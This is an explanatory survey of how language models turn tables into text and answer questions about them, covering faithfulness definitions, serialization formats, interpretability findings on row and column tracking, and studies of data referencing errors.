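# How faithfully language models put structured data and tables into words

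## What it means to put a table into words faithfully

Data-to-text generation means writing text from structured input such as tables, records or database results. Canada's weather service used it in the early 1990s to turn forecast data into bulletins in English and French, and people now ask general-purpose language models to write up sales figures, patient records and survey results. In a closely related task, table question answering, a system answers a question in ordinary language from a given table. The two tasks differ mainly in who chooses the content. Someone who asks a question determines what the answer has to contain, whereas someone who asks for "a short report on these figures" leaves much of that choice to the system.

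In both tasks, the sentence can be wrong even when the data are right. The table below covers two imaginary clinics over half a year and is small enough to check by eye.

| Clinic | Quarter | Visits | Cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Q1 | 412 | 96 |
| North | Q2 | 398 | 103 |
| South | Q1 | 275 | 61 |
| South | Q2 | 301 | 58 |

If someone asks how many visits South had in Q2, a question-answering system should return 301. A data-to-text system might write that North's visits fell between the quarters while its costs rose. That is also correct, though neither "fell" nor "rose" appears in any cell.

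### Agreement with the data

A text is faithful if it agrees with its input data, whether or not those data are true. It can include figures that are derived from the table rather than copied. For example, the two clinics had 1,386 visits in all, a number that isn't in the table but follows from it by addition. A figure computed over several rows, such as a total, count, average or maximum, is called an aggregate. Here are five ways to get the clinic table wrong.

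| Error | False sentence | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | "North had 275 visits in Q1." | 412; the 275 visits were South's |
| Wrong aggregate | "The clinics had 1,286 visits in total." | 1,386 |
| Wrong unit | "The total cost was $318." | $318 thousand |
| Wrong period | "North spent $103 thousand over the half-year." | $199 thousand; $103 thousand is Q2 alone |
| Omission | "The figures cover three quarters of clinic activity: North Q1, North Q2 and South Q1." | Four; South Q2 is missing |

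Only the sentence with 1,286 contains a figure that can't be found in the table or worked out from it. The 275 and the 103 are both in the table, and 318 is the correct sum without its "thousand". The error in those three is in the binding, the link between a number and what it describes. The sentence that leaves out South Q2 names three quarters that are in the table, and its only wrong number is the count.

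The clinic errors all contradict the data, but a text can also add claims that the data neither support nor contradict. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of output "intrinsic hallucination" and the second "extrinsic hallucination". In its basketball example, the data give the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, so a report that puts the team at 18-4 contradicts them. The same report adds that Houston has won six of its last seven games, which may well be true, but the data don't include recent results.

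The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on summarizing documents, where they had slightly different meanings. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) classifies errors by where their material comes from. An intrinsic error misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic error adds material from outside it. Both definitions classify "North had 275 visits in Q1" the same way, but they differ on the false total of 1,286. That figure is not in the table, so it looks extrinsic by source, yet it contradicts the four rows. Testing for contradiction is more useful for tables, because so many correct statements contain numbers that appear in no cell.

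A single sentence can mix supported and added material. In "North's visits fell in Q2 because two nurses left", the table supports the fall in visits but not the reason for it. Ji and colleagues grant that such additions may be true and even helpful, but they note that most of the literature treats them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. They also note that tolerance for additions is very low when the input is structured data.

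### Truth is a separate matter

Suppose a clerk entered 412 in a table as North's visits for Q1, when the real count was 421. The sentence "North had 412 visits in Q1" is faithful to the table but false, and correcting the figure to 421 would make it true but unfaithful. Whether either version counts as a mistake depends on the standard. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) requires anyone alleging a hallucination to first name the reference world that counts as true, the inputs the model could see, and the policy for settling conflicts between sources. Most research on tables uses the table itself as the reference world, which makes checking tractable but doesn't catch errors in the table, such as the clerk's.

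Faithfulness is hard to enforce in practice. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) describes a pilot study in which experts checked generated advertisements against their data. Some of the advertisements claimed that a place had "an amazing atmosphere", which no record supported. The researchers encouraged the experts to accept such claims, reasoning that nobody could easily prove them false in court. As van Deemter concedes, this replaces the question of whether the text follows from the data with the question of whether it is likely to be true.

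### Completeness

Whether a text leaves something out is a separate question, which van Deemter handles with logical entailment. One statement entails another, written ⊨, if the second must be true whenever the first is. Testing entailment in both directions, from data to text and from text to data, yields five cases.

| Case | Data ⊨ text? | Text ⊨ data? | Example from the clinic table |
|---|---|---|---|
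| Well matched | Yes | Yes | All eight figures, each with its clinic, quarter and unit |
| Too weak | Yes | No | "North had 412 visits in Q1." |
| Too strong | No | Yes | All eight figures, plus "North hired a nurse in Q2." |
| Independent | No | No | "North hired a nurse in Q2." |
| Contradictory | No; the data entail that the text is false | No | "North had 275 visits in Q1." |

Under this scheme, nearly every useful sentence about a table is too weak, because it leaves out most of the cells. Van Deemter therefore limits the full scheme to tasks that require the system to express all of its input. A summary must still follow from the data, but it needs to include only the important data. Leaving something out therefore counts as an omission only if the task requires it. For example, it is an omission to leave South Q2 out of a list of all the quarters, but it is sensible to leave it out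 of an answer about Q1.

Readers also draw conclusions from what a text leaves out. If the sentence about the clinics read "the figures include North Q1, North Q2 and South Q1", it would be true, but many readers would conclude that South had reported only once. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane, from which listeners infer that none is coming.

Vague words make these definitions harder to apply to real texts. For example, data showing a temperature above 22°C may or may not support the phrase "a warm day". Calò (2026), in *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, was the first to try the logical scheme on real data-to-text material, and found it feasible but "not straightforward". Human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain. Any measured error rate for faithfulness is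 therefore somewhat uncertain, though less so for a wrong visit count than for a word like "warm".

### From rules to prompts

How likely such errors are depends a good deal on how the system turns the data into sentences, and that method has changed twice.

Early systems followed rules written by programmers. Reiter (1996), in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, found that they mostly helped people write routine documents such as business letters and weather reports. Almost all of them first selected the information to communicate, and later stages planned the sentences and produced the grammar. According to *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, information moved through these stages in one direction, with no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. In the simplest version, a template, the programmer writes "[clinic]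 had [visits] visits in [quarter]" and the software fills each slot from the matching field of one record. The software cannot give the North clinic South's visits unless someone wrote the rule wrongly, and that mistake can be found and fixed. The drawbacks were stiff prose and the need for new rules for each subject.

Neural systems learned from examples. Engineers trained a network on thousands of pairs of data and human-written text, and the network produced its sentences word by word, without a separate step in which it chose which facts to state. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) measured how accurately such systems reported data. Their dataset, RotoWire, pairs about 4,900 professionally written summaries of basketball games with the statistics of each game. Each game has 628 records on average and a summary has about 337 words, so the system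 has to select which records to include. The researchers used a second program to extract the factual claims from each generated summary and counted the share that matched a record. That share was 71.8% for the best neural system and 99.3% for a crude template.

The extraction program made mistakes too (it gave even the human-written summaries only about 92%), but a gap that large would remain after allowing for some measurement error. One neural summary gave both teams the same record of 38 wins and 26 losses and said the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets. The template also made errors, ending every summary with a stock sentence in which one team plays the Dallas Mavericks next and the other travels to the Bulls, whatever the real schedule. This is an addition in the strict sense, and it barely affects the matching score.

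Part of the trouble lay in the training texts. Sports writers watch the game, so they can include details that box scores don't record, such as the statement in one RotoWire summary that Miami held a single lead in the first five minutes. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) identifies this kind of ungrounded content as a major obstacle to learning accurate statements. A network trained to imitate such writing also learns to add details that aren't in the data.

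*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset designed to keep unsupported statements out of the training examples. Each example pairs a Wikipedia table, in which a few cells are highlighted, with one sentence describing those cells. Annotators made the sentences by taking existing ones from Wikipedia and deleting every phrase that the table did not support. The dataset has 120,761 training examples. The highlighting partly determines what the sentence should cover, since a typical table has 87 cells, of which three are highlighted. Even with this guidance and the cleaned examples, human judges found only 76.2% of the best model's sentences wholly faithful, compared with 93.6% of the human-written references. In one output, Western Province won 17–6 a match that it had actually lost by that score. The model did better on coverage, which the judges scored separately, mentioning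 89.0% of the highlighted cells.

WebNLG is at one end of the range because a system does not choose the content and has only to express what it receives. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues used the dataset for a public competition, described in *The WebNLG Challenge* (2017). Its inputs are sets of triples, which are facts in the form subject, predicate, object, taken from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) gives a typical example, in which the triple "Alan Bean, birthPlace, Wheeler, Texas" becomes "Alan Bean is born in Wheeler, Texas". *Triple-to-Text* (2019) counts 25,298 pairs of data and text in the dataset. According to *Step-by-Step* (2019), a neural system won the competition on automatic scores, but the human evaluators preferred a system built on a hand-written grammar.

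LogicNLG, by contrast, is a dataset of sentences that a table implies but does not state. In *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) collected about 37,000 of these for 7,392 Wikipedia tables. One example is "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", whereas "Canada has got 3 gold medals" would only restate a cell. Such sentences are awkward to write word by word, because the model must write the "1" before "gold" or "Mexico", the words that determine which subtraction is meant. When graduate students checked samples of the output, they found that slightly over 20% of the best model's sentences were logically correct and that it could not do sums or averages at all.

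Some researchers tried to regain control by bringing back a planning step. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) describes a network that first lists what to mention and then writes from that list, so a person can inspect the plan. When Parikh and colleagues ran this kind of planning system on ToTTo, it did far worse than the plain networks. They attributed this to the system being tailored to RotoWire's format.

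Today most users paste the table into a prompt. A general model needs no training on the task, handles nearly any subject and writes well, but the user can now control it only loosely, by wording the request and checking the result. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, asked four openly available models for 20 statements per table and found that, without a fixed limit, some wrote more than a hundred and stopped only when they reached the maximum output length. Onderková (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, still describes language models in this role as fluent but factually unreliable.

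How strongly that judgement holds depends on the model. Eida and colleagues used 100 invented tables of 15 rows each, and had a language model write a small program to test every statement against its table. All four models kept almost entirely to entities and values that were in the table. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, did so 100% of the time, but only 48.7% of its statements were true of the table. For both OpenAI models, more than 90% were true. Some of that gap may come from faulty test programs, since the programs agreed with human checkers most often on the largest model's statements, at 97.5%. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of 2026. Within those limits, almost all of the small model's errors were about the relations between rows.

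## How a table becomes a string of text, and how rows and columns get confused

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a person or program must first write a table out as one string. This step, called serialization, can preserve every cell but make some relations between cells much harder to recover than others. This is one reason a model can copy a value correctly but attach it to the wrong row or column.

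### The clinic table in four formats

Each figure in the clinic table belongs to a row and a column. For the 301, the row shows that it is South's figure for Q2, and the column shows that it counts visits. On a page, a reader can look along the row and up the column. In a string, keeping the cells of each row together usually separates the cells of each column, and vice versa.

CSV (comma-separated values) gives each row a line and names the columns once, at the top:

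```
Clinic,Quarter,Visits,Cost ($ thousand)
North,Q1,412,96
North,Q2,398,103
South,Q1,275,61
South,Q2,301,58
```

Here 301 comes directly after "South,Q2", so its row is easy to see. Its column name is further back, with 15 other fields in between. To find it, a reader has to notice that 301 is third on its line and "Visits" is third in the header.

Markdown, a light markup language that many chat programs display as a formatted table, keeps the same order and puts vertical bars between the cells:

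```
| Clinic | Quarter | Visits | Cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Q1 | 412 | 96 |
| North | Q2 | 398 | 103 |
| South | Q1 | 275 | 61 |
| South | Q2 | 301 | 58 |
```

The bars make the cell boundaries clearer, but the reader still has to count along the line to find the column.

JSON, a format for passing data between programs, usually repeats the column name beside every value:

```
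[{"Clinic": "North", "Quarter": "Q1", "Visits": 412, "Cost ($ thousand)": 96},
 {"Clinic": "North", "Quarter": "Q2", "Visits": 398, "Cost ($ thousand)": 103},
 {"Clinic": "South", "Quarter": "Q1", "Visits": 275, "Cost ($ thousand)": 61},
 {"Clinic": "South", "Quarter": "Q2", "Visits": 301, "Cost ($ thousand)": 58}]
```

Reading a single record now takes no counting, but the string is longer and the four visit figures are further apart. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found slightly higher accuracy with JSON than with Markdown or LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science. JSON helped with looking up single values but did worse on calculations that run in order across several rows.

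The last option is to write the table column by column:

```
Clinic: North, North, South, South
Quarter: Q1, Q2, Q1, Q2
Visits: 412, 398, 275, 301
Cost ($ thousand): 96, 103, 61, 58
```

This reverses the situation in CSV. The 301 is on the same line as "Visits" and the other visit counts, but its clinic is now harder to identify because it has to be matched by position. The 301 is fourth on its line, so it goes with the fourth clinic and the fourth quarter. Researchers call this order column-major and the order used in CSV and Markdown row-major.

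### Tall tables, wide tables

If the distance between cells in the string matters, the better order should depend on the table's shape. Row-major text requires counting across many cells when the table has many columns, and column-major text does when it has many rows.

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented tables of 256 cells. The tables came in five shapes, from 64 rows and 4 columns, through 16 by 16, to 4 rows and 64 columns, and every value in a table was unique. The researchers wrote each table in two ways: row by row with the column names listed once at the start, and column by column with each name in front of its values. They asked lookup questions, such as which salary is in the row whose employee is Bob, but with random strings in place of the readable names. The model had to return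 only the value, without any working. With 300 tables per shape, each model answered 3,000 prompts. Both versions of a table had the same cells, question and answer, so any difference in accuracy came from how the table was written.

The three models were Qwen2.5-3B, a version of it trained for programming, and Phi-3.5 Mini. The percentage-point gaps were large at both extremes.

| Model | 64 rows × 4 columns | 16 × 16 | 4 rows × 64 columns |
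|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Row-major ahead by 42.3 | Row-major ahead by 1.3 | Column-major ahead by 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Row-major ahead by 51.7 | Row-major ahead by 6.0 | Column-major ahead by 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | Row-major ahead by 54.0 | Column-major ahead by 17.7 | Column-major ahead by 59.0 |

For the two Qwen models, the gap on square tables is small enough to be chance.

Nearly all the wrong answers were real values from the table, so the researchers could trace each one to its cell. On the widest tables in row-major text, Qwen2.5-Coder picked a value from the correct row 69.0% of the time and from the correct column 4.0% of the time, and it got 2.7% of the questions right. On the tallest tables in column-major text, it picked from the correct column 77.0% of the time and from the correct row 7.0% of the time. With 4 rows and 64 columns, a random guess would land in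 the correct row 25% of the time and in the correct column 1.6% of the time, so the model did little better than chance in the direction that required counting.

In the clinic table, losing track of the column would produce "South had 58 visits in Q2", where 58 is South's cost in thousands. Losing track of the row would produce "South had 398 visits in Q2", where 398 is North's figure.

A follow-up on 16 shapes added a third format, column-major text with all the column names listed at the start instead of beside their values. Accuracy averaged 6.0% in that format, compared with 34.0% for row-major text and 36.4% for the original column-major text. Column-major order therefore doesn't help with wide tables unless the names also sit next to the values. The similar averages for the other two formats hide a large difference on wide tables. On tables with 4 rows and 32 columns, column-major text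 scored 58.0% and row-major 8.0%.

The researchers found a similar pattern in data without rows or columns. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder a list of labelled records such as "Red=apple" and asked which value two groups had in common. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's records were listed together and 11% when the groups were fully interleaved.

There are several reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. All three models are small, far behind the current leading ones, and had to answer without reasoning. Real tables also have meaningful names that can help. Ma and colleagues did not preregister the design, and they discarded one planned comparison as flawed after auditing their own prompts. A stronger model would probably make far fewer errors on 256 cells, but the direction of the errors seems more likely to carry over, since it appeared in all three models. The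 researchers recommend database queries instead of language models for exact lookups in working systems.

Most of the formats people choose between, including HTML and LaTeX, are row-major, and as expected, the choice among them matters less. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, asked models the same 700 questions with the tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored between 57.3% and 58.0% across the formats, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash between 65.0% and 65.7%. The scores are low partly because half the questions were selected as ones that these two models got wrong at least half the time in a screening round. The weaker Qwen3-30B was more sensitive to format, scoring 51.1% with HTML and 46.6% with Markdown.

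The best text format seems to depend on the model. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML and Markdown for 11 AI agents that searched a large collection of documents. Seven agents gave more correct answers with HTML, mostly by modest margins, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

### How a model finds a cell

Researchers have also looked inside models to see how they keep track of rows and columns. Some of their evidence is correlational. For example, a researcher might train a simple predictor, called a probe, to read a cell's column number from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not be using it. Causal evidence comes from changing the internal activity and checking whether the model's answer changes.

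The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, counts table rows and columns is correlational. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used 20 invented Markdown tables to search for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to one recognizable thing. Some features responded to separators in a particular row, and others to separators in a particular column. In larger tables, the model represented row and column numbers along curves much like the one it uses to count characters in a line of text. The researchers had causal evidence for the character count, because overwriting it changed the model's prediction of a line break, but they did not run this test on tables.

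In *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened on tables. They made up 500 tables with 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns, separated the cells with vertical bars, and asked for the value at a named row and column. Most of their results are for Qwen3-4B, which answered about 90% of the questions correctly. They found the same general pattern in four other open models.

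Their main method, activation patching, starts with two prompts that ask for different cells of the same table. The researchers copy part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, then measure how far the model's preference between the two values shifts:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

LD is the model's score for the correct value minus its score for the other value, "clean" is the run with the original question, and "corrupt" is the run with the altered question. An effect of 0 means the copied activity made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it accounted for the whole shift.

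The process had roughly three stages. In the first 16 layers, the model matched the question's words to the row and column names. It located the cell in layers 17 to 23, and the later layers passed the cell's value to the output.

The model apparently needed the row's name to find the right row, but relied on something else to find the column. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on other parts of the text as it processes each token. When the researchers switched off the 20 heads that most strongly linked the question to the right row name, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 5.2%. Switching off the 20 equivalent heads for column names reduced accuracy by only 6.6 points, compared with 13.8 points for 20 heads chosen at random.

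The model instead tracked position by counting the vertical bars. Probes could read a cell's position at the bars from the earliest layers, but at the cells themselves only after layer 15. The column number rose step by step within each row, then dropped back to zero at the line break. Patching supported a causal role for this count. Heads that tracked the column number at the bars had an effect of 0.958, and those that tracked the row number there had an effect of 0.527. Heads that tracked position at the cells had effects of only 0.025 and 0.006.

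The researchers could even move the model's focus sideways. They took the average difference in activity between neighbouring column names, **v**, and added multiples of it to the model's internal state **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + *kα***v**

Here *k* is the number of columns to move and *α* sets the strength of the push. This steered the model towards the value *k* columns away. The researchers also took shifts directly from pairs of columns a set distance apart. These worked better to the right than to the left, with an effect of 1.079 for four columns to the right and 0.367 for four to the left.

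The count was also imperfect, and the row and column numbers that the probes predicted were further from the true ones in larger tables. This would fit the wrong answers on wide tables, because a model that finds the row by name and the column by counting should tend to get the row right and the column wrong. The link is only an inference, since Ma and colleagues did not look inside their models.

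Relying on names may also help explain why models struggle when a question identifies a row by number. In a test by Ahsan and colleagues with pictures of tables, GPT-5.2 retrieved the right column by number at least 93% of the time but the right row at most 5.1% of the time. Some failures were partial, since scoring each field separately raised the row results by about 13 points. When models received the tables as text, finding rows by number was still a main weakness, though several models did better.

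Counting appears to matter for writing tables as well as reading them. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) identified a general mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that tracks how many tokens remain before a target. They list formatting a plain-text table among the tasks that need this tracking.

### Where the model's attention goes

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured which table cells 16 models gave most weight to, using 2,000 examples from four datasets. Attention was spread across the whole table in the early layers, narrowed to a few cells in the middle layers and widened slightly in the late layers. For the question "which nation won the most gold medals?", the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B focused on the cell "China" and the column name "Gold".

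To test whether this mattered, the researchers blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter lowered accuracy only a little for models in the Llama family, but blocking any quarter lowered it sharply for the Qwen models. This is causal evidence that models need to read the table in those layers. It doesn't show that focusing on the right cell produces the right answer, because the block hid every cell at once.

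The evidence for that narrower claim is correlational. On 200 lookup questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time when its middle layers had attended to the correct cell, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 71.2% of the time. When the answer was wrong, the middle layers had not attended to the correct cell in 52.8% of Llama's cases and 74.4% of Qwen's, so nearly half of Llama's errors occurred even though it had attended to the right cell.

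Attention in the early layers was more spread out for HTML tables than for Markdown tables, perhaps because HTML has so many tags, but accuracy usually differed by only one or two points.

*From Table to Cell* (2026) reports less favourable results from comparing models' attention with 1,600 human-checked annotations of the relevant cells. In standard models, which process text from left to right, attention was often scattered over irrelevant rows. Models that can use the text on both sides of each token matched the annotations better and were more stable when the rows changed order. These results are compatible with the narrowing that Wang and colleagues found, since attention can be more focused in the middle layers than in the early ones and still not match the human annotations well. The evidence is also correlational.

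### Merged cells, layered headers and long tables

Counting along a line works only if every line has the same number of cells. Many spreadsheets break this rule with merged cells, which *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (2025) defines as single cells that span several rows or columns. If the clinic table showed each clinic's name once, in a cell two rows high, a CSV export might look like this:

```
Clinic,Quarter,Visits,Cost ($ thousand)
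North,Q1,412,96
,Q2,398,103
South,Q1,275,61
,Q2,301,58
```

The line with 398 no longer contains the word "North", so a model that finds rows by name cannot match that line to North. If the export also dropped the empty field at the start of the line, every value after it would shift one column left, and North's cost of $103 thousand would appear as 103 visits.

HTML avoids this problem because it can record that a cell covers two rows. For the same reason, *Tables Decoded* (2026) argues against simple plain-text formats for complex tables and recommends OTSL, a notation for table structure. But keeping the structure doesn't always improve the answers. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), Markdown flattened the merged cells and layered headers that HTML preserved, yet its accuracy on the two datasets was never more than 0.7 points below HTML's, and it used 8–17% fewer tokens.

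Layered headers cause a different problem. Suppose someone rearranges the clinic table so that each clinic has one row, with the quarters under "Visits" and again under "Cost":

```
Clinic,Visits,,Cost ($ thousand),
,Q1,Q2,Q1,Q2
North,412,398,96,103
South,275,301,61,58
```

Now two columns are named "Q1", so a model has to combine two header lines to know that 96 is a cost. *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats and found that accuracy fell in all of them on HiTab, a dataset in which most tables have layered headers. HiTab may be harder for other reasons too.

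Yen, Lin and Tseng (2026), in *DeepTable*, tried to give the model the missing relations directly. During additional training, they added a term to its attention scores:

**S** = *α*_row **B**_row + *α*_col **B**_col

**B**_row contains a 1 wherever two tokens share a row and a 0 elsewhere, and **B**_col does the same for columns. The model learns a weight for each, *α*_row and *α*_col. This method raised accuracy on HiTab by an average of 7.85 points across three models, compared with an earlier method that gave each token only its row and column numbers. On TabFact, where all the tables have simple headers, the gain was 0.16 points. The HiTab average probably overstates the gain, because the researchers took the comparison figures for two of the models from the earlier publication. They reran the earlier method themselves for the third model, and the gain there was 2.98 points.

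Long tables are hard for language models even when their structure is simple. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) counts a table as long if it has 100 rows or more. On these tables, GPT-4o answered only 28.9% of questions correctly when it read the table directly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 15%. Accuracy was 62.9% when a language model instead wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language, and a database program ran it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind current models, but the comparison shows that accuracy depends heavily on whether a language model or a database program reads the table. A database stores each value under its column, so the program doesn't need to count separators in a string to find it.

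### Tables that are partly prose

Real tables often contain sentences as well as separate values. The main experiment by Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani measured what this does to accuracy when the information stays the same. They took structured tables, had GPT-4o choose suitable columns and draft sentence templates, and then merged the chosen columns into a single column of text. In the clinic table, the visits and costs might become:

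```
| Clinic | Quarter | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| South | Q2 | The clinic had 301 visits at a cost of $58 thousand. |
```

Several systems answered the same questions about both versions of each table. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched a human checker's on 96 of 100 samples.

| System | How it answers | Structured | Partly prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reads the table | 45.4% | 41.9% |
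| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reads the table | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reads the table | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Basic SQL system | Writes a database query | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| XiYan | Writes a database query | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| H-STAR | Combines both | 49.5% | 47.1% |
| Weaver | Combines both | 62.2% | 57.7% |

The systems that wrote queries were the most accurate on structured tables and lost the most when values moved into sentences. A query can select the "Visits" column but can't easily extract the number 301 from a column of notes. The models that read the table directly lost at most 3.4 points, but they started much lower. Weaver, which divides the work between SQL and a language model, did best on the tables that were partly prose.

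Prose did not improve the direct readers' results overall, even though a sentence puts the label right beside the value, much as JSON does. But it often helped them when the original tables had missing or unclear column names, because the sentences supplied the labels that the headers lacked.

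## Wrong and missing cells when models answer questions about tables

Most tests of table question answering score only the final answer, so they can miss errors in the working that models often write out first. Suppose someone asks which clinic had more visits in Q2, and a model replies that North had 412 and South had 301, so North had more. North is the right answer, but 412 is its Q1 figure. It had 398 visits in Q2, so anyone who copies the reply into a report will include a wrong number.

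Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, counted such errors in models' intermediate steps as well as in their answers. They call them data referencing errors and divide them into two types. An incorrect citation is a value or label that doesn't match the table, because the model either took it from the wrong row or column or made it up. In one example, a model gave "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)" as the name of an award, but that entry was in the "Organization" column and the award was "Best Supporting Actress". Omitted information means leaving out values that the task requires. In another example, a response listed every row of a table except "Oct 23".

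Mistakes in arithmetic or in understanding the question don't count as data referencing errors. For example, a model might correctly cite 398 and 301 as the visits for Q2 but add them up to 689 instead of 699.

### Counting the errors

Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, as an LLM judge to grade other models' responses. Sonnet had to check that each value a response cited was in the table and was attached to the right entity, row and column. It also had to check lists for missing items. Reasoning models often write very long responses, so the researchers split them at words such as "Wait", which tend to mark the start of a recheck, and had Sonnet grade one segment at a time.

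Sonnet also received the correct answer to each question, because it could otherwise accept a confident but wrong response. One table of Olympic medals gave the Soviet Union "\*7\*" gold medals and 3 silver. A model listed the 7 as silver and concluded that the Soviet Union had won the most silver medals. Without the correct answer, Sonnet approved every figure, including the 7. With the answer in its prompt, it identified the 7 as coming from the gold column and Sweden as having the most silver medals, with 4.

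Three annotators with PhD-level training checked 100 of Sonnet's judgments and on average considered 92.67% of them correct. That average doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors, so low error rates are especially uncertain. Knowing the correct answer may also help Sonnet more when a response's final answer is wrong than when it is right. If so, the study undercounts errors in responses that reach the correct answer.

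The researchers report three ratios. Let D be the responses with at least one data referencing error, C the responses with a correct final answer, and I those with an incorrect one:

DRE rate = |D| / |all responses|

Correct-in-DRE = |C ∩ D| / |D|

DRE-in-Incorrect = |I ∩ D| / |I|

The DRE rate measures how common data referencing errors (DREs) are. Correct-in-DRE is the share of responses with a DRE that still reach the correct answer, and DRE-in-Incorrect is the share of incorrect responses that contain a DRE.

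### Error rates by model and task

The main test used WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables with 4,344 test questions. The nine models were all open ones.

| Model | Correct answers | DRE rate | Correct-in-DRE | DRE-in-Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.76% | 35.52% | 32.99% | 56.35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.69% | 16.18% | 46.66% | 35.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.14% | 14.04% | 46.89% | 32.63% |
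| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.32% | 17.56% | 23.85% | 23.60% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.10% | 19.29% | 35.08% | 52.41% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47% | 46.04% | 26.90% | 66.61% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.78% | 37.96% | 35.96% | 60.45% |
| Llama4-Scout | 55.71% | 46.48% | 30.66% | 72.77% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.38% | 5.71% | 38.31% | 16.29% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors, with the biggest drop between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Across families, size predicted error rates poorly. Meta's Llama4-Scout had the highest error rate, although the researchers ran a compressed version, which may have reduced its accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had by far the lowest.

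Higher accuracy did not always come with a lower DRE rate. Other researchers had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on table tasks to make Table-R1-Zero-7B. This raised accuracy by almost 33 points, but it also raised the DRE rate slightly, from 17.56% to 19.29%. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B differed by only 1.24 points, but Qwen3-8B's DRE rate was about two and a half times that of gpt-oss-20b.

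Yang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on four other datasets. Its DRE rate was 10.55% on TableBench, which contains fact-checking and numerical questions, and 14.06% on SciTab, where the model decides whether a table in a scientific paper supports a claim. On FinQA, which has questions about financial reports, the rate was 33.57%.

On ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with highlighted cells, models write descriptions, and 18.45% of their responses had an error. The results also list an "accuracy" of 14.06 for ToTTo, but this score measures overlap with human-written text, since a description can't simply be marked right or wrong.

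All these tests used JSON. The table format made some difference on WikiTableQuestions, where the error rate was 14.34% with Markdown and 17.54% with CSV, but no format came close to eliminating the errors.

### Right answers from wrong cells

The percentages for Qwen3-8B on WikiTableQuestions are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts.

| | Error found | No error found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
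| Correct answer | 286 | 3,065 | 3,351 |
| Incorrect answer | 324 | 669 | 993 |
| Total | 610 | 3,734 | 4,344 |

A test that scores only final answers would pass all 286 responses in the first cell. They make up 46.89% of the flawed responses and about 8.5% of the responses with correct final answers. The latter share is about 26% for Llama4-Scout and about 3% for gpt-oss-20b.

A model can misquote a cell and still answer correctly if the answer doesn't depend on the exact value. In one SciTab example, Qwen3-8B misquoted a score of 0.714 as 0.704 while checking whether another method's score of 0.763 was higher, but 0.763 is higher than both. SciTab, where answers are only true or false, had the highest Correct-in-DRE ratio, 65.57%. A model may also correct an error later in the same response.

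The reported Correct-in-DRE ratio for TableBench is 13.43%, but the other three figures for that dataset imply about 35%, so at least one of the four must be wrong.

According to the table of counts, Sonnet found no data referencing error in two-thirds of the incorrect answers. Those answers presumably went wrong at a later step, such as a calculation, or because the model misunderstood the question. The other 324 did contain such an error, but Yang and colleagues point out that it did not necessarily cause the wrong answer.

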